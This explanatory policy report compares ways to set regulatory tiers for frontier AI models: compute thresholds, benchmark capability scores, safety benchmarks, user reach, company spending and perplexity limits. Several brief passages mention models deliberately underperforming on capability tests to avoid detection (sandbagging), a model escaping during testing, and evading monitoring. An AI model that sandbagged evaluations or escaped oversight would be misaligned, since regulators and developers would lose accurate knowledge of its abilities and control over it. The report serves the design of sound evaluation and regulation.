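A newer estimate is faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its compute and the quality of its training methods:

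capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. From three generations of Meta's Llama models they estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability is therefore:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times

This figure is also uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The oldest Llama family gives 5 times a year and the newest gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), which reviews several estimates, gives 3 to 60. The next table applies some of these rates to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

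| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for the same capability a year later | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 6 times (central estimate of 2025) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |
| 60 times (highest estimate) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

Training efficiency may not improve at the same rate for all models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend strongly on scale. In small experiments, all the improvements it tested combined made training only about 8 times as efficient. It extrapolated that, at the scale of 2023 models, switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone made training about 350 times as efficient. Most of the progress came from that switch and one other change, so the next large gain could also come suddenly.

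Even so, the central estimate gives a rough idea of how often to expect a model like D's. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, matching Grok 4's general ability with a hundredth of its compute would take about two and a half years. By then the leading developers should have more capable models, because they can use the same efficient methods and so far have generally used the savings to train better models instead of spending less. Models that match the current leaders across the board with 1 percent of their compute should therefore be rare, but models that match older leaders, and can do everything that made them dangerous, will be common.

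A fixed compute threshold works better for identifying the most capable models of the moment than every model above a fixed level of danger. If training keeps getting more efficient, someone may eventually be able to train a dangerous model on a few ordinary chips, and compute thresholds would then be of little use.

### Capability added after training

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, yet the compute that officials would count may barely change.

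Letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it, by reasoning at length or making several attempts, can also make it more capable. The compute thresholds in force don't count this run-time computing, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that this omission may lead policymakers to underestimate a model's effects. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers training thresholds useful for initial screening but insufficient on their own. These methods can make a model below a threshold as capable as some models above it.

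*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calls extra run-time computing a big challenge for compute thresholds, but says that it eventually stops helping and that getting past that plateau takes a lot of research. A model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to make use of 100,000 times its normal run-time computing. If the threshold included run-time computing, the same model would be above or below it depending on how someone used it, which a developer can't know in advance.

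Erben and colleagues would leave run-time compute out of developers' thresholds for a similar reason, since downstream companies often decide how much to use. They would still count run-time compute that is part of training, as with AlphaGo Zero.

Run-time computing also helps models above the threshold, so it does not necessarily change which ones are the most capable. Its cost per use discourages large-scale misuse, but is less of an obstacle to an attacker who needs to find only one serious flaw in one important system. Dangerous-capability tests should allow plenty of run-time computing, because a developer that tests its model with little of it may underestimate what a determined user could do.

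### Compute and capability in recent models

The scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built makes it possible to check how well compute explains the differences between recent models. With their value for k, ten times as much compute raises capability by:

0.168 × ln(10) ≈ 0.39 points

The US threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU threshold of 10^25. Better methods alone raise capability by about 0.3 points a year, so a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP could be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP about 1.3 years earlier, if its developer had kept up with all of the leading developers' methods. The best models improve faster, by about 0.55 points a year, because their developers also use more compute.

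Compute predicts capability less well in comparisons between individual models. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 1.3 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. Under the formula, that difference should add about 0.05 points, but Grok 4 scored 2.51 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. Most of the gap must have other causes, probably chiefly that xAI trained Grok 4 to reason at length before answering. o3-mini, which OpenAI offered as a small, cheap reasoning model, also scored well above GPT-4.5, at 2.29. The scale favours mathematics and reasoning, which raises the scores of such models, but those skills also matter for cyberattacks.

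A company can train a strong model without a huge cluster, as DeepSeek did. It trained V3 on 2,048 chips, while Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40 percent utilisation, DeepSeek's cluster would need about 140 days to reach even the EU's threshold, which is longer than most training runs last.

Outsiders can't yet make the same comparisons for the leading models of 2026, because there are no reliable public figures for their compute. The evidence from 2025 shows that more compute doesn't always mean a more capable model. Erben and colleagues write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability "has weakened" as developers do more at later stages. The correlation would lose most of its value if developers stopped training larger models and kept improving old ones with little extra compute. The study found no sign of this in 2025,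 but OpenAI's retreat from ever-larger models with GPT-5 was at least a step in that direction.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini show that this is too strong a claim about individual models, but it holds up better for companies. The ten best models on the 2025 scale were within about 0.2 points of each other and included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which all have enormous amounts of compute. Even o3-mini came from a company that had trained much larger models, so a compute threshold would have identified OpenAI even if it had missed o3-mini.

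Compute is weakest as a guide to particular skills. Erben and colleagues say it does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks, and Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better at coding than you would expect from their overall scores. A developer that concentrates on one field could therefore match the leaders there long before it matches them overall. A model like D's would rarely rival the leading models across all fields, but it is quite plausible that one could rival them in cyberattacks.

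Training compute correlates with capability strongly enough to justify asking developers above a compute threshold to identify themselves, test their models and report what they find. More evidence is needed to show that a model above the threshold needs a particular safeguard, or that a model below it is safe.

A compute threshold can safely be higher if regulators can also designate dangerous models that fall below it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 so that the AI Office can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This is reasonable in the EU, where the Commission has that power. The US states already use 10^26 without it, so they depend much more on the correlation between compute and capability, which its own defenders call crude.

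## Other ways to set the tiers: capability tests, reach and company size

A legislature that does not want to use compute as a proxy for capability can set tiers by testing models directly, or by looking at who uses and builds them. The most detailed plans for this are in six studies by outside experts, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released in October 2025 to inform its work on the EU AI Act. The studies are not official policy, but the EU could adopt a capability test without rewriting its definition of the upper tier, because Article 51 of the Act already lists "indicators and benchmarks" among the tools for identifying high-impact capabilities.

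### A single score for capability

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine a model's benchmark results into one number and compare it with the score of a reference model. They tried this on 33 models with four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions with ten possible answers each), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). The method works like this:

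1. For each benchmark, subtract the average result of all the models and divide by the spread, so that every benchmark is on the same scale.
2. Find the weights with principal components analysis, a statistical method that looks for the weighted sum that best tells the models apart. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so a single sum captured 69 percent of the variation.
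3. Apply the weights to a new model's results.
4. Put the model in the upper tier if its score is at least as high as the reference model's.

With the first step folded into the weights, the regulator multiplies each result by its weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The weights are:

| Benchmark | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 |
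| HumanEval | 1.98 |

The reference model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores 0.99. Suppose a new model gets 70, 50, 60 and 85 percent on the four tests:

(2.60 × 0.70) + (3.27 × 0.50) + (2.30 × 0.60) + (1.98 × 0.85) − 5.25 ≈ 1.27

This model would be in the upper tier. If it had got 40 percent on GPQA-diamond instead of 50, its score would be 0.94 and it would be in the lower tier.

Choosing the reference model is as much a political decision as choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o only as an illustration, and by July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. The weights matter less, because the four tests count almost equally when put on a common scale. A regulator could therefore use a plain average, which would be easier to defend in court.

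A capability score can rank models in the opposite order from compute. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, although Meta used eight times as many chips to train Llama. Of these two models, only DeepSeek's would be in the upper tier with GPT-4o as the reference.

The tests are also cheap. The study suggests excluding any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 would have similar cut-offs. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, in which they work as agents on software and machine-learning tasks.

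This saves small developers money, but it could miss developer D, whose model was trained with little compute but matches the leading models at cyberattacks. If D's model got 60 percent on MMLU-Pro, testing would end before anyone tested its programming or hacking. Even if the model took every test, averaging the scores can hide one excellent skill.

### Saturated, faulty and deliberately low scores

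A benchmark stops separating the leading models once they all score near the maximum. On the original MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to Understanding AI, a newsletter. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without having seen the answer key.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the three best models are within one percentage point of its maximum, and let the regulator lower that maximum to allow for faulty questions. Their formula had limited room from the start, since a perfect result on all four tests scores 4.90 and OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025. They therefore recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. Each new set of benchmarks needs new weights,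 though, so a developer could not easily compare this year's score with last year's.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues described earlier, avoids some of this trouble. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. A regulator using such an index could drop an outdated benchmark without starting a new scale.

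A badly run test is harder to guard against. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from the bottom of the 33 models because it kept running out of its token allowance before it gave an answer. A regulator who relied on the table would have exempted it. In the same table, Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, scores 73 percent on the hard mathematics problems, against 57 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Llama figure is almost certainly wrong, and may be one of the few missing results that the researchers filled in statistically. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures.

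Some developers will want a low score, and they could get one by training the model to fail or running the tests carelessly. The study proposes banning training on the test questions, keeping some questions hidden, and using the regulator's result if it is substantially higher than the company's. Detailed instructions leave little room for carelessness on question-and-answer tests but more on agent tests, where results depend on the tools around the model.

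Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would think less of the model. This should deter a company from making a leading model look mediocre, but not from lowering its score by the few points needed to fall below the threshold. Their safeguards target dishonest companies rather than models that deliberately underperform without being detected, as Astra could when OpenAI pushed it to.

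Even an accurate test score comes too late to trigger duties during training. According to *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, the full range of a model's capabilities may be easier to understand after its release.

### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

General ability is also different from a tendency to cause harm. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test how a model behaves when someone asks for dangerous help or it has an opportunity to deceive. One such benchmark, AILuminate, covers 12 kinds of hazard and includes private prompts so that developers can't prepare for them. Many models fail it more than 10 percent of the time.

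Because thorough safety tests are expensive, Vanschoren proposes running them in two stages. Every general-purpose model would get a cheap capability test and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. A model would get detailed tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons if it exceeded the capability threshold or if its developer intended it for a sensitive field such as medicine or critical infrastructure.

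Vanschoren argues that a model behind the frontier could still help with cyberattacks, but the proposed first stage has no test for that. D's model could pass the quick check, fall short of the capability threshold, and never reach the cyber tests. The simplest fix would be to add a short hacking test to the first stage, which seems feasible because Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks fairly mature.

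Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at a much earlier stage. In one of OpenAI's manipulation tests, an AI tries to talk another AI into transferring money, but the result is weak evidence of how well it could persuade a person. A survey found 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover only narrow topics.

The proposal also leaves open whether a model enters the upper tier after a bad result on either kind of test or only after bad results on both. A bad result on either should be enough, because otherwise a developer could escape the heavier duties by training a very capable model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone could then remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning, especially if the developer had published the model's parameters.

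### Counting users

Annex XIII of the AI Act also mentions a model's reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure it. The measure counts people who interact with a model directly and excludes those who only read its output. Each company that offers access to a model would report how many people in the EU use the model through its service each month, and the regulator would add up the figures.

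The difficult part is access through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use the model. One API customer may run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues would have the app's operator report those users separately. Suppose a developer has 3 million users of its own chatbot and 2,000 API customers, one of which runs an app with 1.5 million users. Another company hosts a copy of the same model for 500,000 people:

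3,000,000 + 2,000 + 1,500,000 + 500,000 = 5,002,000 users

Anyone who uses two of these services counts twice. The researchers expect this double counting to be negligible, which may be optimistic for a popular model. They also leave out people who run a model on their own computers, so the total would be too low for some open models. They reject public substitutes such as download counts. They also reject surveys, because few people know which version of a model they are using.

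Röttger and colleagues suggest that companies might have to report once they have thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and that reach might count as a risk factor once a model has millions of users. As a precedent, the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users, about 10 percent of the EU's population. WhatsApp came under those rules in January 2026 because its Channels feature had 51.7 million users, PPC Land reports. Companies can still dispute a clear threshold. According to DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, Amazon challenged its designation in court although its own published figures were above the threshold.

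Reach is a sensible measure for the harm Röttger and colleagues have in mind. A chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias does little damage in one conversation but might shift public opinion over millions of them, even if the model is far from the frontier. They concede that reach alone is not a plausible cause of catastrophe. A model with only a few users could help a group build a weapon, and a model that escapes during testing may have no users outside its developer. Some of the EU's upper-tier duties, such as protecting a model from theft, would do nothing about bias. A separate tier with its own duties would suit widely used models better.

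### No more than a year behind the best

In their paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it trails the best one by a year or less. In practice, the threshold is the best score from a year ago. If the best model scored 150 points on some index a year ago and the best now scores 162, a new model needs at least 150 to be at the frontier.

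This definition doesn't need updating as models improve, and it includes models that reach the threshold with very little compute. It covers systems as well as models, so it also accounts for tools a developer adds after training.

A tier for models within a year of the leaders still needs an agreed test, and its effect depends on the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years covered as over the two before. A year's delay therefore means a much larger gap in ability than it used to. The tier is reasonable if the purpose is to give society a year to prepare for each new ability, but it suits a small regulator less well because it may include many models.

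A law would also have to specify whether unreleased models count. If a developer keeps the best model in-house, other companies can't know how far behind they are. D's tier depends on whether matching the leaders in a single field is enough.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

California already uses a revenue threshold to test for company size, but only among developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A legislature could instead drop the compute test and regulate every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI.

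The best argument for this is that many of the duties, such as having a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers and guarding against theft, apply to the whole company rather than to any one model. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to examine companies as a whole. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of AI systems, computing hardware and company decision-making, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Rules for companies would therefore cover internal models without a dispute over when a model goes on the market. They would also cover a small, cheap model like o3-mini if it came from a large developer.

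Spending is also fairly predictable and is documented in invoices and payroll records. A company would know its status for the year ahead instead of recalculating it for every training run, and it would gain little by stopping a run just below a compute threshold. Someone would still have to define AI spending, because a company like Google uses the same engineers and data centres for many products.

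Suppose the only test is whether a developer has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, which is the amount in the FRONTIER Act without that bill's compute and revenue tests. Developer C, the rich company slightly behind the frontier, would be covered if it had spent $2 billion, even though its model is below the American compute threshold. Developer B would be exempt if it had spent $400 million, even though its model used as much compute as A's. D would almost certainly be exempt too.

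Small firms can build dangerous models, and this is the main objection to company-based rules. The California Report made it with the example of DeepSeek, and Röttger and colleagues reject staff numbers and revenue as measures of reach because a small provider may serve many people. Efficiency gains make the problem worse. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as the central estimate discussed earlier suggests, then training compute that costs $1 billion today would cost this much in two years, even at constant prices:

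$1 billion ÷ 6² ≈ $28 million

A spending threshold would probably cover the first company to reach a dangerous capability and miss many of the companies that reach it later. It is a good way to decide which companies need audits and internal safety committees, but a poor way to decide which models need safeguards.

### Perplexity and limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that is closer to compute but includes gains in efficiency. Perplexity, the subject of Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before later training teaches it to reason at length or follow instructions. The lower the perplexity, the better the prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

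perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time models began to solve open mathematics problems. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations.

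The proposal would limit what developers build, not what they disclose. Companies would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki gave no figure for the first limit. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Rupture Brief reports that they named no outside body to verify compliance.

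Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning after pre-training. Developers can shift the figure by changing the training mix or the format of the test. And a cap on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the figures.

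The Japanese news item *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports some of Kaplan's data, which illustrate the first drawback. The index is Anthropic's measure of general capability.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pre-training | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. GPT-4o and o1 are 15.5 points apart but have almost the same loss, so no limit on loss could have separated them.

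Perplexity may still be a better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A METR commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this argument. Perplexity would also be available before the later stages of training, which would be useful for a disclosure law. But a regulator would need a secret text to test every company's models on. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would place outside evaluators inside the companies.

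### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler's first filter already implies a combined scheme, since test results decide what a developer above the compute threshold owes. Vanschoren's scheme starts with a cheap capability test instead. That would reach more models, but only after training. A law could use both. Suppose developers above 10^25 FLOP have duties before training, and every general-purpose model takes a short set of tests that includes hacking:

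| Developer | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Notify the regulator and secure the model against theft | Full tests for dangerous abilities; safeguards and disclosures that match the results |
| C | The same | Full tests; only light duties if they find nothing dangerous |
| D | Nothing | The short tests reveal its hacking ability, which leads to full tests and safeguards |

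B would have the same duties as A despite its low revenue, though the state might help it pay for the tests. The short tests need not be a heavy burden on small developers. At the study's limit of $1,000 per benchmark, six would cost at most $6,000, which is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $3.5 million that D spent on training compute. Staff time would add to the cost. The scheme would still not protect D's model from theft during training, before anyone knew it was dangerous.

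Under such a scheme, regulators should treat high and low scores differently. A weak model can't hack a hardened network by accident, so a high score on a well-designed test is good evidence of a dangerous ability. A low score may mean that the model is harmless, that the developer ran the test badly, or that the model held back. High scores could therefore add duties automatically. A developer above the compute threshold that wanted lighter duties would need an outside evaluator to confirm its low scores. For example, an evaluator checking DeepSeek-R1's result would soon have noticed that the model kept running out of tokens.
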